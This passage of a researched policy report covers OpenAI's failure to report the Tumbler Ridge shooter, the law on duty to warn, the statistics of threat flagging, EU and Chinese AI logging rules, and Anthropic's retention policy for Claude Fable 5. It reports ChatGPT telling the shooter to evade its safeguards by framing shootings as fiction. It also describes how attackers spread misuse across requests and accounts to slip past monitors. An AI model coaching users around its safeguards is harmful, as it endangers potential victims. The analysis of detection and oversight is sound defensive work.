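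The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the 30 complaints also allege that the reviewers found a credible threat to real people, and that the department responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but has no direct knowledge of it.

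OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false". He said the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part in their decisions. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a report. No court has yet tested these allegations.

The province also claims in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". This is possible but hard to prove. Harrison Dupré reports that police had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed its guns. Officers who knew this would have had good reason to take a call from OpenAI seriously. But removing the guns had not prevented the attack, and several months before it Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she owned semiautomatic rifles.

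### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI wants the lawsuits over the shooting moved to Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the victims, police, health workers and school officials are all in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to give evidence. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, replied that the decision not to report was made in the United States.

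The company also denies that it had any duty to report. It said the same after a gunman who had allegedly consulted ChatGPT carried out the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In that case, it argued that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A fuller version of OpenAI's motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits became public on 7 December. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that her use fell by over 90% after she complained about a newer version.

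These numbers help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT aided the attack. They help less on whether it should have reported her, because 1,800 refusals form a pattern that a search across her sessions could have found. Some of the refusals may have come from the second account, which OpenAI did not know was hers.

### The request for the chat history

Sharma confirmed that OpenAI had refused British Columbia's request for Van Rootselaar's chats, and said that "we should all be asking them why" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). One plausible reason is that the province had announced in July that it was preparing to sue, so it was asking as a future opponent in court. The police, who were investigating the crime, could use a warrant.

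OpenAI then asked the court to seal the chats that the plaintiffs quoted in their filings. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December but allowed narrow redactions, including of advice on weapons and explosives. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she reasoned that the press had already published many of the exchanges, the RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it.

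Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Her finding leaves open whether the Act covers chatbots, but a provider that wants judges to treat chats like email will now have to address an unfavourable decision. The filings became public on 8 December, eleven weeks after Sharma complained of the refusal, and anyone could then read long extracts from the chats.

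### The threshold for a report

O'Leary's letter gives OpenAI's reasoning in June 2025 and its rule in February 2026.

| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI looked for | Credible and imminent planning | Imminent and credible risk |
| Target, means and timing | Apparently important | The user need not discuss them |
| Difficult cases | No outside help mentioned | Mental health and behavioural experts assist |
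| Van Rootselaar's first account | Banned, not reported | OpenAI says it would report it |

O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have relaxed its criteria before the attack. If it did, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence. The letter mentions no such check. Keeping flagged chats for a long time lets a provider reread old cases after it learns that its criteria were too strict.

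The word "imminent" is also a problem. OpenAI says it would now report the June 2025 account, but an attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. OpenAI must therefore be using the word loosely or relying on signs in the chats that the letter doesn't describe. There is a case for dropping the word, since police and doctors can do more the earlier they are warned.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, explains how a chat reaches the police:

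1. Automated tools flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained staff read the flagged text, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. Investigators assess a small number of serious cases against structured criteria, with help from experts if needed.
4. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

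The statement does not give the number of cases that reach the last step, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reports ten people a year or ten thousand. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* found "a handful of instances" in which AI companies had reported disturbing content, but its review covered only public records and local news. Anthropic words its standard differently, saying that it will disclose limited information if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property.

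### The therapist's duty to warn

OpenAI argues in its motion that it does not have the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). That duty goes back to a killing in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him and let him go, nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

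In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists who know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. They might warn the potential victim or call the police. A state statute later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

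A chatbot provider resembles a therapist in some of the ways that mattered to the court. People tell it things they tell nobody else, and it can easily pass on a warning. It also has a weaker excuse for silence, because a therapist who warns a victim breaks a professional promise of confidentiality, while OpenAI's privacy policy already allows the company to disclose chats to protect public safety.

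The plaintiffs' biggest legal obstacle is the requirement of an identifiable victim. The chats described in the press involve imaginary attacks on places such as malls and schools. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court rejected a claim by the parents of a murdered boy. The county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, but he had not said which one.

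That limit makes sense for warnings to victims, because a therapist cannot usefully warn a whole neighbourhood, but it makes less sense for reports to the police, who can visit a person and check for guns without knowing who they might shoot. A legislature writing a new rule for AI companies could reasonably leave the limit out.

OpenAI's reviewers also don't know a user the way a therapist knows a patient. They can't ask the user what she meant, and they may not know her real name. They do have an exact record of everything she typed, and few therapists have such a record of their sessions.

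Psychiatrists argued in *Tarasoff* that they could not reliably predict violence. The court answered that the therapists in that case had predicted it and then failed to protect the victim. British Columbia could give the same answer if it proves that OpenAI's reviewers judged Van Rootselaar dangerous and recommended a report. If the reviewers found no credible planning, as OpenAI says, the difficulty of prediction becomes a strong defence. OpenAI also has to make this judgement about hundreds of millions of users, compared with a therapist's few dozen patients.

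### Why most flags point to harmless people

Suppose a service has one billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack this year. A classifier that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else would flag 99 planners and about 100,000 harmless people, because there are ten million harmless users for every planner. These numbers are invented, and a real classifier would probably do worse.

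If human reviewers then read every flagged case and recognise 90% of the planners, the result depends mostly on how many harmless users they clear.

| Stage | Planners | Harmless users | Chance that a given person is a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| After the classifier | 99 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After reviewers who clear 99% of harmless users | 89 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
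| After reviewers who clear 99.9% of harmless users | 89 | About 100 | About 1 in 2 |

At 15 minutes a case, reading 100,000 cases takes 25,000 hours, or about a dozen people working full-time for a year. A large provider can easily afford that, so accuracy is a harder problem than cost.

Reviewers can clear many people the classifier flagged by mistake, such as a novelist, a history student or someone frightened by the news, but they cannot find the planners it missed. In this example, they also wrongly dismiss about ten of the planners it flagged. They cannot distinguish between two people who write the same thing for different reasons. According to a Mother Jones report relayed by The Canadian Press, ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get round its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional or hypothetical. A user who does this leaves a record that looks much like a thriller writer's.

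The police can check records outside the chat. Suppose they find that officers once took guns from a reported person's home, and suppose this is 20 times as common among the planners OpenAI reports as among the harmless people it reports. The chance that the person is a planner then rises from 1 in 12 to nearly two in three. A provider that waits until it is nearly certain may therefore never report, because the evidence it lacks is in a police file. But reporting at 1 in 12 means giving the police the names and private conversations of about 1,000 harmless people a year.

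### How sure a provider should be

Whether that is acceptable depends on the benefit of reporting a planner, *B*, and the harm of reporting a harmless person, *C*. A report is worth making when the probability that the person is a planner exceeds *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose a correct report does 50 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. The threshold for reporting is then 1/51, or about 2%. Even with the less accurate reviewers, about 8% of the people whose cases remain after review are planners, so the provider should report those cases. It shouldn't report every flag, because only about 0.1% of flags are correct.

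This result assumes that the police prevent the attack. If they succeed only one time in ten, the benefit falls from 50 to 5 and the threshold rises to about 17%, so the less accurate reviewers should no longer report the cases they pass on. Poddar's release shows that police failure is a realistic worry. A province that wants more reports from AI companies also needs police and mental health services that can act on them.

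The harms of a mistaken report are easy to underestimate because each falls on one person and rarely makes the news. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone who is mentally ill and frightened, and such visits sometimes end in injury or death. A police record can affect a person's job or immigration status even if officers find nothing. The New York Times reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

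Frequent reports could also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a visit from the police may stop mentioning them, and will then miss any advice to get help. Therapists raised the same concern about *Tarasoff*. Nobody yet knows how large the effect would be for chatbots, and such advice can fail repeatedly, as it did 500 times in Van Rootselaar's case.

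A provider has options between a ban and a call to the police. OpenAI already alerts some parents when a linked teenage account shows signs of acute distress, and in April it promised to let adults name a trusted contact. These measures are gentler, but they would be dangerous if the user wanted to hurt the person alerted, and Van Rootselaar's first victim was her mother.

A ban on its own may be the worst choice for a user whom reviewers consider dangerous. It closes the account that the company is watching and leaves the person free to open another. A provider that bans someone for planning violence should at least keep enough information to recognise them when they return.

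### Canada's response and the case for a legal duty

After the attack, the Canadian government threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed its practices, and it reconvened an expert panel on online harms that dated from Justin Trudeau's time as prime minister, according to The Logic. OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems. The company set these commitments itself and can change them.

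British Columbia wants binding rules, and its government has called on Ottawa to set standards for all AI companies, including "clear reporting thresholds" (B.C. government, 2026). Sharma was still calling for "strong national safeguards" on the day the province sued (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*). The suit may not produce a rule soon. *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (2026), a lawyer's newsletter, describes the legal theory as new and the obstacles as real.

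Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that nobody examines AI companies' safety systems except those who profit from them. The criticism is fair even if Kwon is right about what happened inside OpenAI, because a company decides in private whether to report someone, and the public learns of a wrong decision only after an attack.

American law already requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it. That duty is easier to apply than a duty to report violent chats would be, because the image is itself evidence of a crime and software can match it against known images. A violent story is usually legal, so a duty to report every violent chat would overwhelm the police with harmless cases. A better rule would require a report once trained reviewers have concluded that a user poses a credible danger to others. It should also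 require companies to publish how many reports they make and how many the police find groundless.

Even that rule would give providers a reason to review fewer chats, since a company whose staff never read a conversation could not reach the conclusion that triggers the duty. Lawmakers could require providers to look for threats, but Meta says it cannot see into its Incognito Chat, and a service like that could not comply without giving up the privacy it offers.

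## Laws on keeping AI records in the European Union and China

The European Union and China both have laws on what companies must record and when they must delete it. In both places, some rules set a minimum period for keeping records so that an authority can later check what happened, while others forbid companies to keep personal data longer than they need it.

In the EU, the AI Act of 2024 sets the minimum for record-keeping, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits it.

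### The AI Act's logging duties

The logging duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems fall into two groups. The first, set out in Annex III, covers sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). The second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

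The Act divides record-keeping duties between the provider, which sells a system under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider may be a software vendor that buys its model from another company, such as OpenAI. The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 12* and *Article 26* pages and on *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

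| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Vendor | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
| 18 | Vendor | Keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale |
| 19 | Vendor | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 21 | Vendor | Give an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

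Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, logs must help people notice when a system may have become dangerous or has changed substantially. They must also help the vendor track the system's performance after sale and the deployer monitor its operation. Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose requires it, for example when its mistakes take a year to surface. Banks keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires.

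The Act does not require event logs to be transcripts, and it lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the vendor decides which events serve the three purposes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, suggests logging an event each time the system produces an output, with details about it.

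*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, times and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. This is a good reason to record who reviewed a result and whether they changed it, but a weaker reason to store more of what people typed, since a few words of metadata can show that a recruiter overruled a ranking.

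Most general chatbots fall outside these articles. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, places chatbots in a separate category with transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. This changes if someone uses a chatbot for a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose model can take on both the vendor's and the deployer's duties.

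### Later dates and a gap for older systems

None of the logging duties had taken effect by December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

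The Omnibus did not change Articles 12, 19 and 26, but its transitional rule matters almost as much as the delay. A system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. The rule uses the date when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and still sell the same design to new customers in 2029 without the required logs. Few AI products stay unchanged for that long, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

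### Which authorities may ask for logs

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale follow EU rules, may request a high-risk system's logs from the vendor. Deployers must also cooperate with these authorities. A body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality agency, can obtain information it needs for its work through the market surveillance authority. A rejected job applicant has no direct right to the logs under these articles.

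The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT and Claude. The Omnibus lets the Office inspect premises, copy records and order a company to retain any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. The power to order retention resembles the preservation order in the New York Times case, but it doesn't require a lawsuit. It also extends beyond high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did not postpone it to 2027. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which should make it harder for a record kept for a safety check to be used in an unrelated dispute.

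The Omnibus also gives chatbot companies a new reason to monitor use. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. The EU lists abuse detection as a possible safeguard and says companies that keep control of a system through a website could also track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. The ban does not set a retention period.

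### What the GDPR requires of chat records

The GDPR applies to any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU while offering them a service, and the AI Act leaves it intact. Four of its rules matter most for chat records:

- **Purpose limitation:** a company must collect data for stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them.
- **Data minimisation:** it may hold only the data those purposes require.
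- **Storage limitation:** it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require.
- **Access and erasure:** people can ask for a copy of their data, normally within a month, and can demand deletion in many circumstances.

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but a company must be able to justify the period it chooses. Anthropic would therefore have to explain to a European regulator why it needs to keep chats for five years for training, or for 30 days when they involve its most capable models. The right of access probably covers classifier scores as well as the text of chats, because a score attached to someone's account is information about that person.

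A company may refuse a request under the right to erasure if EU law or a member state's law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. An American court order is neither kind of law, which helps to explain why the agreement that ended OpenAI's preservation duty left out European data. For a work account, the employer is the first place to send an erasure request, because the AI company normally acts on the employer's instructions.

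### The Italian fine that a court annulled

European regulators have done little to test these rules on chatbots. The best-known attempt followed a fault on 20 March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April, after OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training.

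In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without a proper legal basis, informed users poorly, and failed to verify their ages or report the March 2023 breach to the authority.

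The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that the violations had ended before that date. The court held that the case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not reached a final decision by then.

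The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, and Ireland's regulator will presumably take up the allegations. In March the Garante could still appeal. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* had no later entries in late November, but it may have missed an appeal.

None of the findings concerned how long OpenAI could store a conversation, so the main question about chat records would have stayed open even if the fine had stood. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that no other European authority has issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. It also credits regulators with results they achieved without fines. Ireland's regulator got Meta to pause AI training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year, and got X to stop using such posts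 to train Grok. European regulators have had some success in changing what companies train on, but much less visible effect on how long companies keep chats.

### A hiring tool under both laws

Suppose a German logistics firm buys a tool for ranking job applicants that went on sale after the new rules began. On 10 February 2028 the tool scores application 217, and on 1 March the applicant receives a rejection. The Act does not specify which fields hiring tools must log, so the table shows one reasonable way to satisfy both laws.

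| Record | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| Time of the scoring and version of the tool | Keep in the log until at least 10 August |
| Application number, score, rank and any error messages | Keep in the log until at least 10 August |
| Recruiter who checked the result, and any change | Keep in the log until at least 10 August |
| CV and cover letter | Keep outside the log until the applicant can no longer sue |
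| Photograph, family details and health information that the job does not call for | Keep out of the tool; delete any copies at once |
| Recruiter's trial prompts and rough summaries | Delete once the firm has made its decision |

A rejected applicant in Germany normally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination and a further three months to sue, so the last day to sue in this case is 1 August. The firm could therefore delete both the log and the CV at the end of August, unless the applicant has made a claim. Deleting them together makes sense because the score is hard to check without the CV.

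If the applicant asks the firm in April to delete everything, it is unclear which law takes priority, because each makes an exception for the other. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply when EU law requires a company to keep data. No court has had to resolve this, because the logging duties have not begun. The sensible reading is that the firm should keep the short log for six months, with the GDPR limiting what goes into it, and should still delete the photograph.

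If the vendor designed the tool to copy every CV into its automatic log, the employer may have to keep text that it should never have logged. Before buying, an employer should find out whether the tool does this and whether it sends CVs to an outside model, because the company running that model may keep its own copy. The employer also has to tell applicants that it uses the tool, and they can then ask for their scores under the GDPR.

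### China's rules on logs, names and illegal content

Italy has also banned DeepSeek, and the ban was still in place in March 2026. In China, DeepSeek is subject to the Cybersecurity Law. As amended from 1 January 2026, the law requires network operators to record how their networks run and any security incidents, and to keep those logs for at least six months. This is the same minimum as in the EU's AI Act, but it covers ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems. The law does not explicitly require network logs to include what users type.

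Other rules link the logs to real people. China's 2023 provisions on "deep synthesis" cover technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. They require companies to verify users' identities, for example by mobile phone or identity card number. Companies may not let unverified users publish content through the service. Because Chinese phone numbers are registered to named people, the authorities can usually trace an account to its owner.

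China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, have been in force since 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 11, companies may not collect unnecessary personal information, "illegally retain" inputs and usage records that could identify a user, or illegally pass them to others. Companies must also respond when people ask to see, copy, correct or delete their information. The Personal Information Protection Law lets companies keep personal information only for the shortest time necessary, unless another law or regulation sets a different period.

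These limits resemble the GDPR's, but they ban only keeping records "illegally", so a company may keep an identifiable chat whenever another rule requires it. Article 14 of the Interim Measures is one such rule. When a company finds someone using its service for illegal activity, it must warn the user or restrict or close the account, keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities. When it finds illegal content, it must stop generating or transmitting the content, correct the model and report that too. The deep synthesis provisions require companies to check both inputs and outputs, using software or human reviewers, so they cannot avoid the duty to report by not checking.

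Chinese law thus contains the duty to look that Canadian law lacks. It sets no threshold like OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", and it covers far more than violence. The Interim Measures prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. If a student in Chengdu asked a chatbot to write a leaflet calling for an end to one-party rule, the company would have to refuse and might also have to keep her prompt and report her. The limit on keeping identifiable inputs would not protect her, because the company would be keeping the prompt lawfully. A student in Lyon could request a similar leaflet against the French government without triggering any duty to report.

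Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to put visible labels on much AI-generated content. If a company provides a copy without the visible label at a user's request, it must log who received it and keep that log for at least six months. This monitoring is more targeted than general logging rules because it records only people who ask for content without visible labels, which is easier to misuse.

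### Compelling access, and what a user can do about it

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Can demand logs of high-risk systems from December 2027; data protection authorities can already demand personal data they need for an investigation | Can inspect services and require technical and data support |
| Police | Depends on national law; OpenAI's Irish company asks for an order authorised by a judge | Can require help with criminal and national security investigations |
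| Reports without a request | No general duty to report illegal chats under the AI Act or the GDPR | Required for illegal content and illegal use |
| User's remedies against the company | Complaint to a regulator, court action, compensation | Complaint to a regulator, court action, compensation |

From 18 August 2026, a separate EU regulation on electronic evidence lets authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data directly. A judge must approve any order for content. The regulation covers services that let users communicate with each other or that store data for them as a defining feature, and it is unclear whether this includes chatbots. If it does, a French judge could get a user's chats from OpenAI's Irish company without going through the Irish courts.

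China's Data Security Law requires police and state security agencies to follow "strict approval procedures" when they collect data, but it does not require a judge's approval. The duty to report may matter more in practice, because through it the authorities learn about some chats without requesting any data.

A user in China can sue a company that refuses a request to see or delete personal information. If the company's handling of the data causes harm, the company has to prove that it was not at fault. Users in the EU can also claim compensation for distress, and once the high-risk rules apply, people seriously affected by certain AI-assisted decisions can demand an explanation from the deployer.

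Users' legal options in the European Union and China differ most when the state has the record. A European can challenge an unlawful demand in a national court and, eventually, at the European Court of Human Rights, if they find out about it. Chinese courts do not accept administrative lawsuits over police actions under the criminal procedure law. A student in Chengdu could sue a chatbot company for leaking her prompt to a stranger, but she would have little chance of stopping the police from reading it.

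## Claude Fable 5: thirty days of records as a condition of use

A provider can also set its own minimum retention period. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. To use the model, customers had to agree to have their prompts and answers stored for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform, even to customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements.

Fable 5 was the first generally available model in what Anthropic calls its Mythos class. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations may use, but adds safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under the storage rule: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

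Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models, citing a US export control directive. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) reports that access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the rule still in force.

### Who had to give up zero retention

Most customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), the rule affected only organisations that used zero data retention (ZDR) with the Claude API, the coding tool Claude Code, or Claude on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that the requirement overrode agreements these organisations had negotiated, with no opt-out. This applied only to requests to the new models, and older Claude models remained available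 under ZDR.

Customers who buy directly from Anthropic turn on storage separately for each workspace, a section of their account with its own access keys. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, requests to Fable 5 return an error until an administrator selects 30-day retention and accepts additional terms. The change applies only to later requests, and the customer's other workspaces keep zero data retention (ZDR).

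A law firm could therefore use Fable 5 in one workspace for research on published judgments and keep clients' papers in another, with an older model and ZDR. This works only if staff paste each text into the right workspace. The firm also couldn't use Fable 5 for client work, where it may most want the best model.

### Where cloud customers' text goes

Many companies buy Claude through Bedrock, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Before Fable 5, Bedrock did not pass prompts and answers to the companies that made the models. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, AWS told customers that once they opted in, their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

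Those terms did not last. The table compares the June and November versions of AWS's *Data retention* documentation.

| Fable 5 on Bedrock | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the customer must choose | Share data with the model's provider | Allow review by AWS |
| Who receives the text | AWS and Anthropic | AWS only |
| Retention period | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Does the text leave AWS? | Yes | No |
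| Whose staff may read it | Anthropic's | AWS's |

The change came early. By July, Anthropic was already telling customers that retained Bedrock data stays in AWS. Customers who chose the June setting do not need to change it, because AWS no longer shares anything under it.

Under the present terms, one fewer company can read the text, but AWS reserves the right to review any request to Fable 5, whether or not a classifier has flagged it. If a customer lets Bedrock send requests to whichever data centre has room, AWS stores the text where it processed the request, which may be in another region.

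Keeping the text in AWS makes some attacks harder to detect. If an attacker splits a campaign between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, each company holds only part of the evidence, and neither can connect the requests unless they share information.

On Google's cloud, retained data also stays with the cloud company. For Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic explains how to turn retention on but doesn't state where the data goes. Amazon customers can also get Claude through a second service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself. An employee who knows only that their employer "uses Claude through Amazon" therefore can't tell who has the retained data.

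### Who may read the text, and what lasts longer

When Anthropic holds the data, its staff cannot read it by default. Under the terms in force in December 2026, a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example when automated systems flag it for potential harm. The system logs each access, and reviewers cannot change or suppress the log.

A log of reviewers' access deters misuse only if someone other than the reviewers checks it. The help page does not list what an entry contains, but a useful entry would need at least the reviewer's identity, the time and the reason for access. Eligible customers can add audit logs to see access for themselves, and can use their own encryption keys.

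The original wording was stricter. The Hacker News user lebovic (2026) linked to the page on launch day in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. At that time, employees could access a conversation only if it was flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. Anthropic also promised that reviewers' tools would prevent them from exporting, copying or downloading anything. By July it had removed the word "serious" and the promise about copying. Anthropic may still use the same tools, but it no longer promises this to customers. The June and July versions referred readers to a technical white paper on threats to the retained data and the controls against them. The December version omits that reference too.

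Anthropic normally deletes the text automatically after 30 days. In June the exceptions were text in a safety investigation and text the law required the company to keep. The December page replaces the first exception with text that automated systems have flagged. This could cover much more text, because software can flag a conversation that no person ever investigates. Anthropic's list of covered models still uses the older wording and describes 30 days as a minimum.

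The exceptions matter because Anthropic's usual two-year limit applies to flagged text. In the discussion of lebovic's post, one user objected that the company had promised deletion after 30 days only "in almost all cases", and concluded that it could keep data as long as it liked. That overstates what the terms allow, but customers cannot predict which of their conversations the exceptions will cover.

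### Why Anthropic wanted a history

Anthropic's main argument is that some attacks, such as state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and the best-of-N jailbreaking described earlier, are visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a simpler example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. An engineer might ask either question, but together they could amount to a plan for a break-in.

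Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that attackers spread such work over several accounts, and that some steal a business customer's credentials. If a thief uses a hospital's API key, the provider sees a valid key from a trusted customer, and the requests look strange only to someone who knows what the hospital usually asks for.

Both points are sound reasons to keep some kind of history, but they don't establish what it should contain. One common way of finding attackers works even if the history contains no text.

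### Counting flags

Suppose a classifier produces weak flags, which are too unreliable to act on individually. On average, an honest user triggers one flag per 1,000 requests and an attacker triggers one per 20. Over 200 requests, the honest user can expect 0.2 flags and the attacker 10.

If the flags are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely, the number of flags follows a binomial distribution. The chance that a user reaches a threshold of *k* flags in *n* requests, at a rate of *p* per request, is

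P(X ≥ *k*) = 1 − Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *k* − 1.

For 200 requests, the results are:

| Flags needed before the provider acts | Honest users caught | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | More than 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.7% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 5 | About 2 in a million | 97% |

A provider that acted on a single flag would disturb nearly a fifth of its honest users. Waiting for five flags would disturb almost none of them and still catch 97% of attackers. The provider can only count flags across requests if it keeps each score after answering the request, so the example supports Anthropic's claim that checking requests one at a time is not enough.

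But the provider needs only the scores for this, and Anthropic already kept those under the older ZDR agreements. For ZDR customers who bought directly from Anthropic, it could have counted flags without storing any prompts. On Bedrock, where model makers did not see the traffic, Amazon would have had to count the flags or pass on the scores.

A provider can also keep scores longer than text, which helps it detect attackers who spread out their requests. If the attacker in the example sends one request a day, a 30-day record holds 30 requests and, on average, 1.5 flags. The chance of finding five flags in any given 30-day period is below 2%. If the provider kept only the scores, but for a year, it could count flags across all 200 requests.

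### What the text adds

Anthropic could already keep flagged sessions under ZDR, so the new rule added the text that no classifier flagged at the time. That text is the most intrusive part of the record, because nearly all of it comes from people who have given the company no reason for suspicion. There are several reasons to keep it anyway.

Real flags are not independent, because a person paid to test a company's defences may ask the same questions as an attacker, day after day. Suppose that among a million honest users, 1,000 are such testers and trigger flags at the attacker's rate. The threshold of five would then catch about 974 testers and only two other honest users. If the service also had 100 attackers, it would catch 97 of them, so about nine in ten of the people above the threshold would be innocent. The scores can't separate the testers from the attackers. A reviewer who reads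 the conversations may find the name of the client who ordered the test, though an attacker can invent one.

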